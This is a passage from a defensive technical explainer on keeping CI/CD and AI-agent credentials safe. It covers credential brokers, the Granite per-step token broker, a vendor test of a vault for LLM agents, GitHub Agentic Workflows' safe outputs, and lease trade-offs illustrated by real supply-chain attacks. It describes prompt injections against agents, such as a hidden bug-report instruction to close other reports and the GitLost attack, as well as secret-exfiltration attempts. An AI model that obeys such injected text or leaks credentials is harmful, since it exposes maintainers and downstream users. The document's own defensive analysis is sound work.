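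But hostile code that can read the job's files or memory may be able to copy the private key too. A hardware chip can keep the key from leaving the machine. In October 2026, Vault added a login method for Linux machines that uses one such chip, the Trusted Platform Module. HashiCorp says this method limits the reuse of stolen credentials on other machines. Hostile code with access to the chip could still use it to sign requests while the job is running.

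## Brokers that use a credential on a job's behalf

A broker lets code use ordinary passwords and tokens without being able to copy them, as such a chip does with a private key. The broker keeps the credential outside the job and adds it only to approved requests.

Anyone who holds the date library's calendar key can copy it to any computer and make any request the calendar service accepts with it. If a broker holds the key instead, a job must send each request that needs the key through the broker. The job can't copy the key, and it can do only what the broker allows, for as long as the broker recognises the job. A lease, by contrast, gives the job a credential that it can copy.

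### One request through a broker

Suppose the maintainers move the calendar key from GitHub's store to a broker. The library's test job then looks up the date of Easter 2027 as follows.

1. The job starts with a placeholder where it used to find the key. The placeholder is a random string that the calendar service would reject. The job's network settings direct its requests to the broker.
2. The test sends its request with the placeholder as the key.
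3. The broker identifies the caller, for example by matching the placeholder to the job that received it.
4. The broker checks the request against a policy. The maintainers might let this job look up dates but not change the account's billing details.
5. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request to the calendar service.
6. The service replies to the broker, which passes the answer to the job.

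If the policy doesn't allow the request, the job gets an error and the key stays in the broker.

The broker has to read a request to check it, but programs normally encrypt their requests so that only the destination can read them. One solution is to make the job trust the broker's certificate. The job then encrypts the request for the broker, which decrypts it, checks it and encrypts it again for the calendar service.

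The broker must also add the key only to requests for the calendar service. Otherwise, hostile code could get the key by sending a request to an attacker's server. If the service repeated the key in an error message, the job would also receive it unless the broker removed it from the reply.

### Granite: a separate identity for each step

In *Granite*, Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025) describe a broker they built for the repository token, GITHUB_TOKEN. GitHub sets this token's permissions for a whole job, so each step gets every permission that any step in the job needs.

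The paper's example of the problem is a workflow adapted from activeadmin, an open-source tool for building administration pages. When someone opens a pull request, a three-step job checks the formatting of its Markdown files.

| Step | What it needs | What GitHub gives it | What Granite gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the code | Read the code | Read the code, write to pull requests | Read the code |
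| List the changed files | Read pull requests | Read the code, write to pull requests | Read pull requests |
| Check the files and report problems | Write to pull requests | Read the code, write to pull requests | Write to pull requests |

The second step uses tj-actions/changed-files, which an attacker compromised in March 2025. The action only needs to read the pull request, but the job's token would also let it approve one.

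The maintainers could put each step in its own job, but they would have to pass files between jobs. Giving the second step a narrower token wouldn't help, because the runner would still expose the job's token to that step.

Granite instead keeps the token away from all the steps. When a job arrives, the runner passes the token to a controller in a separate container and removes it from the places where steps would normally find it. Before each step, the controller creates a random identifier, which the runner puts in those places so that existing workflows run without changes. When the step finishes, the controller revokes the identifier and the runner stops any processes the step left behind.

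The runner still needs the real token for its own requests, so it keeps a copy in memory. Granite uses a Linux setting to stop other programs from reading that memory, which is where the tj-actions attacker found secrets.

The controller looks up each request in a policy of the form

$$(W, J, C, j) \longrightarrow P$$

where *W* is the workflow, *J* is the job, *C* is the event that triggered it, *j* is the step's position in the job and *P* is the set of permissions the step may use. Each entry also names the action, so a different action in the same position can't use its permissions. For each type of content, such as code or pull requests, the permission levels are ordered none < read < write. The controller accepts a request only if the policy grants at least the level that the request needs.

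To find out what a request needs, the controller compares its method and address with 259 templates for GitHub's API, then falls back on more general rules. It refuses any request it can't classify.

If an attacker has changed the second step so that it tries to approve the pull request, the action finds only its step identifier where the repository token would normally be. It sends the approval request with that identifier, and the network settings route the request through the controller. The controller matches the identifier to the second step of a job started by a pull request. Approval requires write permission for pull requests, but the policy allows this step only to read them, so the controller refuses the request without adding the real token. If the action contacts GitHub directly, the request fails because the action has only the step identifier, which GitHub doesn't accept.

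### How Granite gets its policies

In observation mode, the controller allows every request and records the permissions each step uses. A maintainer reviews the record and approves it as the policy, which the controller then enforces.

The policy includes the trigger because an action can need different permissions depending on which event started the run. On a pull request, tj-actions/changed-files uses the token to get the list of changed files from GitHub. On other events, it compares two versions of the code on the runner, so it needs no token permissions.

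A fixed list of what each action needs would miss such differences. Moazen and colleagues compared their records for 178 pairings of a job with an action it used against one such list, StepSecurity's catalogue. The catalogue had entries for 123 of the pairings, and 105 of those entries matched the records. Seven of the other entries lacked a permission that the action had used, so enforcing the catalogue would have broken those jobs.

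Observation misses permissions that a step needs only in unusual circumstances, so enforcement would later refuse them. If an action is already malicious during the observed runs, the proposed policy will allow its misuse unless the maintainer notices it. The researchers therefore recommend observing versions that the maintainers trust. Maintainers also have to observe a job again after changing its structure, because the policy includes each step's position.

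### Tests of Granite

For the 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers collected 500 workflows with 12,915 jobs from popular GitHub repositories. They used StepSecurity's catalogue to estimate what each step needed and counted a job as overprivileged if at least one step would receive a permission that only other steps needed. They found 5,986 overprivileged jobs, or 46.3 percent.

An estimated 46.3 percent of jobs would still give some step too much access even if the maintainers had set each job's permissions perfectly. This figure isn't comparable with the 99.8 percent that Koishybayev and colleagues reported in 2022 for tokens with needless write access.

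Many of these extra permissions do little harm in a public repository. In a separate test, the researchers ran 39 jobs under Granite and found that 38 were overprivileged. When they ignored three permissions that only allow reading what is already public, the number fell to 14. They picked the jobs to cover a variety of actions, so these results don't give a reliable rate for GitHub as a whole.

Those 39 jobs came from a compatibility test of 48 jobs that together used 127 different actions. They succeeded on both GitHub's ordinary runner software and Granite. Eight others failed on both, for reasons such as a missing Docker image. The last job worked only on the ordinary runner because it needed direct access to Docker, the software that runs the containers. Granite deliberately blocks this access because a step with it could escape its container and reach the controller.

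The compatibility test used observation mode, so it shows that routing requests through the controller rarely breaks a job, but not how often an enforced policy would refuse legitimate work. For example, Granite can't classify requests to GitHub's GraphQL API, so observation mode lets them all through and enforcement refuses them all.

For the security test, the researchers identified 42 overprivileged jobs in popular repositories. In 20 of them, a step had permission to change the repository's code but didn't need it. They chose ten of the 42 jobs and wrote an attack for each, working on copies in a private organisation. The attacks included adding a backdoor to the code, dismissing security alerts, and approving and merging a pull request. All ten succeeded on the ordinary runner and failed under Granite.

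Seven of the ten also tried to get around the controller. They searched for the real token, tried to obtain a new step identifier, reused one that an earlier step had saved, or contacted GitHub directly. None of these attempts worked, but Granite's designers chose the attacks, so an outside attacker might find another route.

Across the 42 jobs, GitHub's rules gave write access to an average of six steps per job, when an average of one needed it. Granite therefore removed write access from about 83.3 percent of the steps that had it. The paper's per-job counts add up to 235 steps with write access before Granite and 40 after. An attacker who controls one of those 40 steps can still make the writes that Granite's policy allows.

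Steps also took 7.9 percent longer on average with enforcement on, or about five seconds more for a one-minute step. Relaying the traffic caused about 90 percent of the delay, and checking the requests caused less than 2 percent. Observation mode added 16.5 percent, largely because the controller had to write each observation to a file.

### What Granite leaves out

Granite covers only the repository token. It doesn't control stored secrets, personal access tokens or the identity tokens that jobs exchange for cloud credentials. In the date library's publish job, Granite could stop a compromised scanner from using the repository token to change the code. But the publishing token would still go to the upload step, and the scanner could steal it by tampering with the upload script. Moazen and colleagues plan to extend Granite to other secrets.

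Steps can also affect one another through the files they share. A hostile step without permission to commit could alter a file that a later step, which has that permission, commits. The controller would receive what looks like an ordinary commit from a step that the policy allows to commit.

GitHub doesn't let customers modify its hosted runners, so Granite needs a self-hosted one. The design assumes each runner handles only one job, so a team moving from GitHub's machines would have to provide a fresh runner for each job. When the researchers presented Granite to GitHub, the company acknowledged the benefits of permissions for individual steps but said it was working on other protections, such as preventing changes to published actions.

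### The Corvic experiment

AI agents often write and run their own code, so a broker for agents has to keep credentials away from programs that nobody has reviewed. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial broker, Corvic Security Vault, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. All five researchers worked for Corvic, so the company was testing its own product.

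The Vault stores each credential in a "connector", along with the address of the service that accepts it and instructions for adding it to a request. The agent's code receives the connector's name but not the credential. When the code sends a request to the connector's address, the Vault adds the credential outside the agent's environment.

On September 27, 2026, the researchers ran a fixed set of checks in the environment where the agent's code runs. In one experiment, a request for the account's details through a GitHub connector succeeded, even though the code had no token and put none in the request. The other experiment used a connector for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

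The researchers then tried to obtain the credentials. They searched the environment variables, including the Linux file that exposed the API key in Claude Code Action, and twelve places where programs often store credentials. They sent requests to three websites that return a copy of whatever they receive, to see whether the Vault would add a credential to a request going to the wrong address. They also tried two addresses from which machines in Amazon's and Google's clouds can obtain credentials, but neither responded. All 16 checks had the expected result, and none revealed a credential.

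The FRED connector kept its key secret but didn't work. It was configured to send the key in a header, a field that accompanies a web request, but FRED expects it in the request's address, so FRED replied that the key was missing. The researchers scored security separately from whether a connector worked, so this failure doesn't reduce the count of 16. The failure shows that a broker needs the right settings for every service it supports, and that a mistake can stop legitimate work without exposing anything.

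Kenney and colleagues also estimated, by judgment rather than measurement, how much the Vault reduces various risks. They scored each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5. The score for a user pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. The score for a connector with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because moving a token into a broker doesn't change the token's permissions.

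The checks were too few to show how often the Vault might fail. They didn't cover prompt injection against a working agent, or redirects, in which a service sends the caller to another address. A broker that followed a redirect without checking the new address could send a credential to the wrong server.

A broker also puts many credentials in one place. The paper cites Hugging Face, which disclosed in June 2024 that someone had gained unauthorized access to secrets stored for applications on its site. The company advised affected users to replace those secrets. A team that moves its credentials into a broker therefore has to protect the broker at least as carefully as it protected the original store.

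### How GitHub Agentic Workflows separates reading from writing

GitHub Agentic Workflows, generally available since October 2026, uses brokers to keep credentials away from an AI agent. Separate jobs carry out the changes the agent proposes. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't.

By default, the agent runs in its own container with read-only access to GitHub and a firewall that limits which websites it can contact. Two other containers act as brokers. An API proxy holds the key for the AI model and passes the agent's requests to the model's provider. A gateway holds the credentials for the agent's tools, which connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to other software.

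The API proxy would block the theft that Microsoft demonstrated against Claude Code Action, because the model key isn't in the agent's process. However, GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that the proxy doesn't authenticate different callers inside the agent's container. Granite, by contrast, distinguishes one step from another. Hostile code in the agent's container could therefore use the model through the proxy without having the key. Rojas reports a default spending cap of $10 per run, which should limit the cost of this misuse.

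Suppose the date library's maintainers use Agentic Workflows to answer bug reports. A stranger reports a wrong date for Easter and hides an instruction in the report telling the agent to close all the other reports. In a public repository, a filter normally limits the agent to content from owners, members and collaborators. The maintainers have to turn this filter off for the workflow, because otherwise the agent couldn't read the stranger's report.

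The agent investigates using its read-only tools. It can't post a comment or close a report itself, so it submits a structured request for each change. GitHub calls these requests safe outputs. The maintainers choose which types to allow, and most types have a request limit. If they allow only comments, with the default limit of one per run, the agent can't close the other reports even if it follows the stranger's instruction.

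When the agent has finished, a second job checks its requests for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*. By default, this job uses the same AI engine as the workflow, with different instructions and no write permission. It may share some of the agent's weaknesses, whereas the fixed limits don't depend on a model's judgment.

If the check passes, a third job posts the comment using a token with write permission. Software filters the text before posting it, for example by removing secrets and links to websites the maintainers haven't approved.

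The same arrangement can protect credentials for services outside GitHub. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes built-in support for Jira and Linear, two services for tracking software tasks, that gives the credentials only to the writing job. A maintainer can also write a custom job for another service. In an example from GitHub's *Custom Safe Outputs*, the agent writes a message for Slack, a workplace chat service, and a later job sends it using a secret that the agent never receives.

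### Configurations that fall outside the protection

The agent doesn't receive repository secrets by default, but GitHub lets maintainers pass credentials to the AI engine, tools or individual steps. If they gave the bug-report agent's tools a personal token with access to every repository, the gateway could keep the agent from copying the token, but the agent could still use whatever operations those tools offered, with all the access the token allowed.

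Maintainers can also give the agent direct write permission. Its changes then bypass the limits on safe outputs and much of the filtering. According to GitHub's older *Permissions* page, the compiler rejects write permissions in a workflow's main settings but not in custom jobs. GitHub's current FAQ lists direct write permission and custom jobs as options, with a warning that neither has the full protection of safe outputs. A custom job can therefore be the weak point in a workflow whose agent is read-only, like the later scripts in most of the cases Wang and colleagues found.

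GitHub doesn't require safe outputs for one write permission, `id-token: write`, which allows a job to request identity tokens but can't change the repository. The permission could still allow changes in a cloud account, depending on the role the cloud provider grants. The compiler displays a reminder to check the provider's rules, but doesn't count it as a warning.

Maintainers can also turn off the sandbox or firewall. Even with the sandbox on, the agent may see more of the machine than the word "sandbox" suggests, because coding agents need compilers and other installed programs. In one mode, GitHub gives the agent's container read and write access to the runner's home directory. GitHub hides selected locations, but the agent could still read a credential that an earlier step left elsewhere in that directory.

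Some safe outputs let an agent take powerful actions. Maintainers can allow it to start other workflows or approve a workflow run that is waiting for permission, and an experimental option can merge a pull request after certain checks. For the date library, automatic merging could send an agent's mistake straight into the next release, even though the agent had only read access.

The maintainers can reduce this risk by requiring a person to approve the writing job through a GitHub environment. GitHub enforces the rule outside the workflow, so the agent can't bypass it. If threat detection is on, it runs first, and the reviewer sees only changes that have passed. The reviewer still has to catch any harmful change the detector missed.

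Limits on what an agent can write don't protect private information if the agent can read too much. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, an attack that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. The attacker used a public bug report to steer an agent that could read private repositories and post public comments, so the workflow already allowed every operation the attack needed.

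## Whether leases limit the damage: the argument premise by premise

The case for leases is that a compromised job will do less harm with one temporary credential than with access to everything in a repository's store. It rests on five premises:

1. A job can misuse only the authority it can obtain.
2. A lease carries less authority than the full set of stored secrets.
3. The issuer can tell a proper request from an improper one.
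4. The credential expires before a thief has finished with it.
5. The issuer is harder to compromise than the job.

The premises depend on one another. If the issuer approved every request, an attacker could collect leases one at a time until they covered every secret in the store. If the issuer were easier to break into than the job, an attacker would target the issuer first. Brokers rely on most of the same premises, but expiry matters less because the job never has the credential.

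### A job can misuse only the authority it can obtain

This premise is almost true by definition, and the tj-actions attack supports it, since each project could lose only the secrets GitHub had delivered to the affected job.

It is hard to work out which secrets a job can obtain, and it can often obtain more than it receives. *Two HashiCorp Bots Pushed Secret-Stealing Code to 12 Repositories* (Singh, 2026) describes an attack on HashiCorp, the company that makes Vault. Two of its automated accounts pushed workflows and test files that stole secrets, and nobody merged the code. An estimate based only on the secrets delivered to existing jobs would have missed the secrets that the new workflows could request.

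A job can also gain authority by interfering with another job, as happened in May 2026 to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains the attack. SLSA is a standard for recording how software was built and protecting the build.

1. The attacker opened a pull request from a fork. A workflow that used `pull_request_target` ran the attacker's code.
2. That code altered files in a cache that the release workflow would later reuse.
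3. The release workflow loaded the altered files, so hostile code now ran in a job with permission to request identity tokens.
4. The code took an identity token from the runner's memory and published to npm directly.

The attacker published 84 malicious package files across 42 packages. Someone reviewing the secrets available to the workflow in the first step would not have predicted this, because a different workflow had the publishing rights.

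The premise holds if "obtain" includes everything a job can get by influencing other jobs, but maintainers then have to examine caches, shared files and branches as well as lists of secrets. Platforms can do part of this work. GitHub's limit on cache writes by `pull_request_target` runs now blocks the method used against TanStack. SLSA's Build Level 3 goes further, requiring the platform to prevent any build from putting false entries in a cache that another build uses. According to SLSA, npm's built-in records meet only Level 2, which doesn't require that isolation.

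### A lease carries less authority than the full set of stored secrets

If a repository has ten equally powerful secrets and a job gets a lease equivalent to one of them, an attacker who compromises that job gets about a tenth of the access that all ten would give. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* describes the credential that npm issues under trusted publishing as short-lived and tightly scoped.

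Narrow scope matters most against a worm, malicious code that spreads by itself, because it needs the credentials it steals to reach more packages. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* reports at least 384 packages and 1,136 malicious versions in one such campaign. After the first wave, the campaign typically spread through stolen npm publishing tokens. If a stolen token covers all of a maintainer's packages, the worm can use it to infect every one of them.

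However, a credential's narrowness comes from its permissions rather than from the lease. A one-hour lease on a database administrator's account carries full administrator rights for that hour. Trusted publishing can also be broad, since TanStack's release workflow could publish dozens of packages. npm's stage-only token can last much longer than an hour, but it can't release a new version without a maintainer's approval.

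The maintainers have to set the scope separately. For example, GitHub lets them allow a trusted publishing configuration to move dist-tags even if it can otherwise only stage releases.

Leases also don't reduce a job's authority unless the maintainers remove the credentials that the leases replace. When GitHub added the dist-tag permission, it left the existing token-based method unchanged. If the date library's maintainers adopted trusted publishing but forgot to delete the old publishing token from the repository's store, the library would have two ways to publish, and an intruder could still take the token.

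The premise is true of a team that narrows each lease and deletes the old secrets. If a team does neither, a lease may shorten a thief's access without reducing what the thief can do.

### The issuer can tell a proper request from an improper one

A signed identity token gives a credential issuer much more information about a request than a password would. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) lists what a maintainer enters for a GitHub workflow: the organisation or user, the repository, the workflow's filename and, optionally, an environment. npm compares these details with the token, so it can refuse a request from another repository even if that request carries a genuine GitHub signature.

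npm can't make this comparison when a release is published with a stored token. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as one from the project's real workflow.

But an issuer can evaluate a request only on the facts it checks, and in 2026 attackers and researchers found several facts that npm didn't check.

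#### Repositories that had changed hands

In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed that more than 1,500 npm packages trusted GitHub repository names that a stranger could claim. In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, Zorz (2026) explains that npm identified each repository by its owner and name. The identity token also contained GitHub's permanent ID numbers for both, but npm ignored them.

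The date library would have been at risk if its maintainers had registered `example-org/dates` with npm, never used it to publish, and then renamed their organisation. A stranger could have claimed the old name, as in the earlier AWS example, and added a workflow with the right filename. npm would then have given that workflow a credential to publish the library.

The information needed to prevent this had been available for years. The sample build record in GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) includes the permanent numbers beside the names.

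Accounts differ on which configurations the flaw affected. Zorz writes that npm did not check the numbers, and mentions no exceptions. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) limits the problem to configurations that had never published a version. This narrower account fits the fix better, because a new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainers publish with it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity.

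Bloom tested the attack on its own package, but nobody knows whether anyone used it on others. The exposed packages together had just over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average. Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub announced the fix on October 2, so strangers could still claim the names for almost four more months. The publishing credentials expired within minutes, as designed, but this gave no protection because anyone who claimed a name could request new ones.

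#### A genuine repository but the wrong branch

On June 1, 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of more than 30 of Red Hat's packages. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reports that the attacker controlled a maintainer's GitHub account but couldn't push directly to the protected main branch, so they pushed a counterfeit release workflow to temporary branches. The nine branches BoostSecurity recovered had lasted between 1 and 73 seconds.

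npm checked the organisation, repository and workflow filename, all of which matched. It didn't check the branch, and it has no setting for this. Maintainers can restrict the branch only indirectly, by requiring a GitHub environment and having GitHub limit which branches can use it. BoostSecurity concludes that Red Hat's packages required no environment, but it inferred this from the successful releases and hadn't seen the settings. PyPI uses the same model.

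#### GHAPPIER

In a third case, npm could have checked every claim in the token and found nothing wrong. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on research by the security company CloudSEK into GHAPPIER, a malicious program hidden in the legitimate npm package `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`. The package provides a server that connects AI agents to other software.

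On September 9, 2026, someone spent 105 minutes using the maintainer's account, which could push to the main branch. The attacker changed three lines so that any push to main would start the release workflow, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow so that it could publish without human involvement. The first malicious version failed to install. The next one worked and remained the latest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds.

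The repository, workflow and branch were genuine, and the release carried valid provenance, a signed record of where and from what source a package was built. npm could not detect that someone other than the maintainer had rewritten the workflow. As Mascellino points out, anyone with push access to the repository could publish the package.

| Incident | What the identity token correctly established | What npm did not establish |
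|---|---|---|
| Abandoned repository names | The repository's current name and the workflow's filename | Whether the repository still belonged to the package's maintainers |
| Red Hat | The organisation, repository and workflow filename | Whether the workflow came from a protected branch |
| TanStack | The real repository, release workflow and main branch | Whether outside code was running in the job |
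| GHAPPIER | The real repository, release workflow and main branch | Whether a maintainer had made the changes |

Better checks would have stopped the attacks in the first two rows. npm could compare permanent numbers, as it now does after the first release, and maintainers can require an environment limited to the `main` branch. According to The Hacker News, npm has also begun refusing identity tokens from workflows triggered by comments. It already refused tokens from workflows triggered by `pull_request_target`.

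More detailed identity checks would not have stopped the TanStack or GHAPPIER releases, because the workflow was the one the maintainers had authorised. Stopping them requires a decision by someone the attacker doesn't control. BoostSecurity says npm's staged publishing, which requires a maintainer's approval, would have stopped the Red Hat attack. Staged publishing would probably have stopped GHAPPIER too, unless the attacker also controlled the maintainer's npm login and second factor. CloudSEK suggests an alert whenever someone changes what starts a release workflow, which in this case would have given about 14 minutes' warning.

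The premise therefore holds reasonably well against strangers, provided the issuer checks the right claims, but it fails against an attacker who can act as a maintainer or run code inside the authorised job. It fails in the same way for AI agents, because the misleading reviews that still occurred under tool restrictions in *GitInject* came from the right agent doing its assigned task.

### The credential expires before a thief has finished with it

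The benefit of expiry looks enormous when measured in hours. Suppose a project stores ten secrets and a particular job needs one of them. The maintainers change all ten every 90 days. That interval is realistic for npm, which limits new write-access tokens to 90 days, according to OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm*.

Suppose a thief compromises the job just after the maintainers have changed the secrets, and nobody notices. To compare the arrangements, add up the hours for which each stolen credential will keep working:

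$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i$$

Here *n* is the number of stolen credentials and *t* is the remaining life of each one. The result is in credential-hours.

| What the thief obtains | Calculation | Maximum credential-hours |
|---|---|---|
| All ten secrets | 10 × 90 × 24 | 21,600 |
| One secret bound to the job | 1 × 90 × 24 | 2,160 |
| One 15-minute lease | 1 × 0.25 | 0.25 |

Binding the secret to the job divides the total by 10, and replacing it with a lease divides the result by another 8,640. The times in each row are maximums. A theft at a random moment would leave half as much time on average in every row, so the ratios would stay the same.

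Short credential lifetimes can limit the damage from some real thefts. Most of the secrets that the tj-actions compromise exposed were useless to anyone who read the log after the job had ended. In the September 2026 campaign, someone used stolen cloud credentials hours after taking them, by which time a 15-minute credential would have expired.

#### What credential-hours leave out

The measure treats every hour as equally valuable to the thief, but much of the harm in a pipeline takes only seconds. Expiry prevents a particular act only if

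$$d + a > L$$

where *d* is the delay before the thief uses the credential, *a* is the time the act takes and *L* is the credential's remaining life. If hostile code starts uploading a malicious package at once and needs ten seconds, a 15-minute lease leaves it more than enough time.

Shortening the lease to five seconds wouldn't help, because the maintainers' own upload also takes about ten seconds and would fail too. A lease has to last long enough for the job to finish, and publishing a malicious package takes about as long as publishing a legitimate one.

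The TanStack attack showed that hostile code in the job can take the identity token and use it to publish its own release, though Socket, a security company, once said the credentials used in trusted publishing "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". The project's tests detected a problem and both release runs failed, but the malicious packages were already on npm. SLSA suggests alerting maintainers whenever a failed run publishes something, which would shorten such an attack but not prevent it.

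The harm can also continue long after the credential expires. GHAPPIER opened a remote connection on computers that started the affected server, and the expiry of npm's publishing credential did not close it. Automated installation can make even a short-lived release dangerous. Zorz reports that Bloom estimates AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and almost 350 on a developer's. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) adds that Bloom blocked one customer's agent from installing a package exposed to the repository-name flaw, though that doesn't mean the package was malicious.

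#### A new lease every day

A hostile step that stays in the workflow can also get a new lease each time the job runs. In the invented project, a daily job would give it 90 leases in 90 days, for a total of 22.5 hours of access, about 1 percent of the 2,160 hours a stolen static secret would provide. But an attacker who needs ten seconds a day to copy the latest data or publish another package could do so every day in either case.

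The Red Hat attacker repeatedly obtained credentials this way, pushing new branches in bursts over about nine and a half hours. The npm credentials were temporary, but the attacker was able to use the maintainer's GitHub account each time. BoostSecurity does not claim that one stolen GitHub credential worked throughout, since the attacker may have had several. The security researcher Adnan Khan told BoostSecurity that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token". PATs are personal access tokens, which let a program act as a GitHub user.

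Because leases expire, an attacker who depends on them is still worse off than one who has stolen a static token. To keep getting them, the attacker has to keep control of the job or of an account that can start it. Once the maintainers remove the hostile step or recover the account, the attacker can't get new leases. A copied static token would keep working until the maintainers also revoked it.

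The repeated requests also leave evidence. The Red Hat attacker deleted the temporary branches, but a public log permanently records their names because each release included signed provenance. In the worm attack that Endor Labs studied, releases made with stolen tokens typically had no provenance, so they left no record of a branch or workflow there.

How much expiry helps therefore depends on what the credential allows. If someone steals a password to a database whose contents change every day, expiry can greatly reduce the harm, because the thief loses access to later data. It helps much less with a credential that can publish software or delete a database, because a single use may be enough to do the damage.

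### The issuer is harder to compromise than the job

A runner is an easy target because it exists to run code, much of it from third parties. An issuer mainly runs its operator's own software and answers a limited set of requests. The operator can also require stronger proof of identity from the few people who manage the issuer.

The breach of CircleCI in December 2022, disclosed on January 4, 2023, is the best-known counterexample among build systems. CircleCI stored environment variables, tokens and keys that its customers' jobs used to reach other services. On December 16, an attacker infected an engineer's laptop and stole a logged-in session for which the engineer had already completed the required two-factor authentication. The engineer's job included creating access tokens for CircleCI's production systems, so the attacker could reach those systems too.

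On December 22, the attacker copied customers' secrets from some of CircleCI's databases. CircleCI had encrypted the secrets, but the attacker also extracted encryption keys from a running program. A customer alerted the company to suspicious activity a week later, and the company understood the extent of the intrusion only on January 4.

CircleCI then advised every customer to replace every secret stored with it. *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023), by the UK Ministry of Justice, which used CircleCI to deploy software, gives a repair time of 673 hours and 34 minutes, or about four weeks. When CircleCI published its account, fewer than five customers had reported unauthorised access to their other systems. The company said it couldn't tell how many of the stolen secrets anyone had used.

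The breach shows that attackers can compromise a central service itself, not just its jobs. This intrusion put many customers at risk through one laptop, whereas a compromised job exposes one project's secrets.

But the CircleCI breach is a less direct test of leases, because the stolen secrets were mostly ones that CircleCI stored and delivered, not temporary credentials that it issued on request. Almost two weeks passed between the theft on December 22 and the public warning, and a stolen 15-minute credential would have been useless for nearly all of that time. CircleCI advised customers to use identity tokens wherever possible to avoid storing long-lived credentials with it.

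Identity tokens remove the stored secrets, but a team still has to trust the platform. An attacker who obtained the platform's signing key could create valid tokens for any customer's jobs, and each cloud provider would accept them if they matched its rules. The CircleCI attacker extracted keys from a running program, so a team shouldn't assume that the signing key is safe.

Whether a lease adds to this risk depends on which systems the team already trusts. If the date library's team replaces a secret in GitHub's store with a GitHub identity token, it still depends on GitHub and the service that accepts the token. If it moves the secret to Vault or a separate broker, it adds another system that an attacker could compromise.

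#### The rules that the issuer follows

An attacker may not need to break into the issuer if changing its rules is easier. The wfx attacker changed the rules by registering a new trusted identity with Microsoft's cloud.

npm has had a similar weakness. Some of its access tokens can skip two-factor authentication so that automated jobs can use them, and those tokens could also change a package's trusted publishing settings. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that npm would end this, with the change expected in early August. Until then, a thief with a suitable token could have authorised a workflow of their own to publish the package and kept that permission after the maintainers revoked the token.

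Since September 2026, an npm package can have several trusted publishing configurations, which GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) describes as independent and additive. An attacker who controlled a maintainer's npm account could therefore add one without disrupting the project's usual releases. Maintainers could overlook the addition more easily than before, since they would have to check the package's settings to notice it.

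The premise is plausible for a well-run issuer but may not hold for every issuer, and the damage is much greater when it is false. A team can limit that damage by restricting what the credentials permit. For example, if the issuer's own account at a service can grant only read access, an attacker who takes over the issuer can't use that account to grant write access.

### The four cases compared

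The premises matter to different degrees in an edited-workflow attack, a hostile step, a prompt injection and an honest mistake. The table below compares the four arrangements in each case. Its last row covers misuse within a valid grant, which can happen in any of these cases when the job has permission to perform the harmful act.

The table assumes that the bound secret is a static credential in an environment limited to a protected main branch. The lease's issuer accepts only jobs from that environment, and the broker identifies the job and limits its requests. The table also assumes that the maintainers have removed old copies of each secret and that a hostile job can't alter files that a more privileged job will use. A broker that can also distinguish between steps, such as Granite, could refuse some requests that the table shows as possible.

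| Case | Repository-wide secrets | Bound secrets | Leases | Brokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder pushes an edited workflow on a new branch | The intruder can copy every secret in the repository's store | GitHub withholds the secret | The issuer refuses the request | The broker refuses the request |
| A hostile step runs in an authorised job | It can copy the delivered secrets, which work until someone changes them | It can copy the bound secret, which works until someone changes it | It can copy a credential that soon expires, and get another on the next run | It can't copy the credential, but can make permitted requests while the job runs |
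| A prompt injection persuades an agent to reveal a credential | The agent may reveal any secret it can read | The agent may reveal the bound secret if its job receives it | The agent may reveal a credential that soon expires | The agent has no credential to reveal |
| An honest mistake puts a credential in a log | The credential works until someone changes it | The credential works until someone changes it, but fewer jobs can leak it | The credential often expires before anyone finds it | The job has no credential to print |
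| Someone misuses a valid grant, for example to publish a malicious version | The release succeeds | The release succeeds unless a reviewer stops the job | The release succeeds if it finishes before the credential expires | The release succeeds unless the broker's policy forbids it |

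## What narrow grants cost: wrong refusals, delay and upkeep

The date library's maintainers have good reasons to leave some secrets in the repository's store. They enter each one once, and any new workflow can use it the same day. They don't have to run another service that might fail just before a release. When a job can't log in, there are few possible causes: a mistyped secret name, a revoked key or an outage at the service it's logging in to. With a lease, the fault could also lie in the identity token, the issuer's rules, the expiry time or the connection to the issuer.

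Some secrets are hardly worth protecting further. Suppose the calendar key allows a thousand lookups a month and takes five minutes to replace. All three maintainers can already log in to the calendar account, so hiding the key from one of them achieves nothing. An intruder with a stolen login could take the key but would gain very little, and the maintainers could spend more time setting up leases than they would lose to a theft. The publishing token in the same store is different because a thief could use it to harm everyone who installs the library.

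GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, recommends short-lived credentials for AI agents but concedes that teams keep static ones for practical reasons. It says short-lived credentials make local development harder, require more supporting services in test environments, and make debugging slower, but it gives no measurements of this extra work.

### Deciding what a task needs

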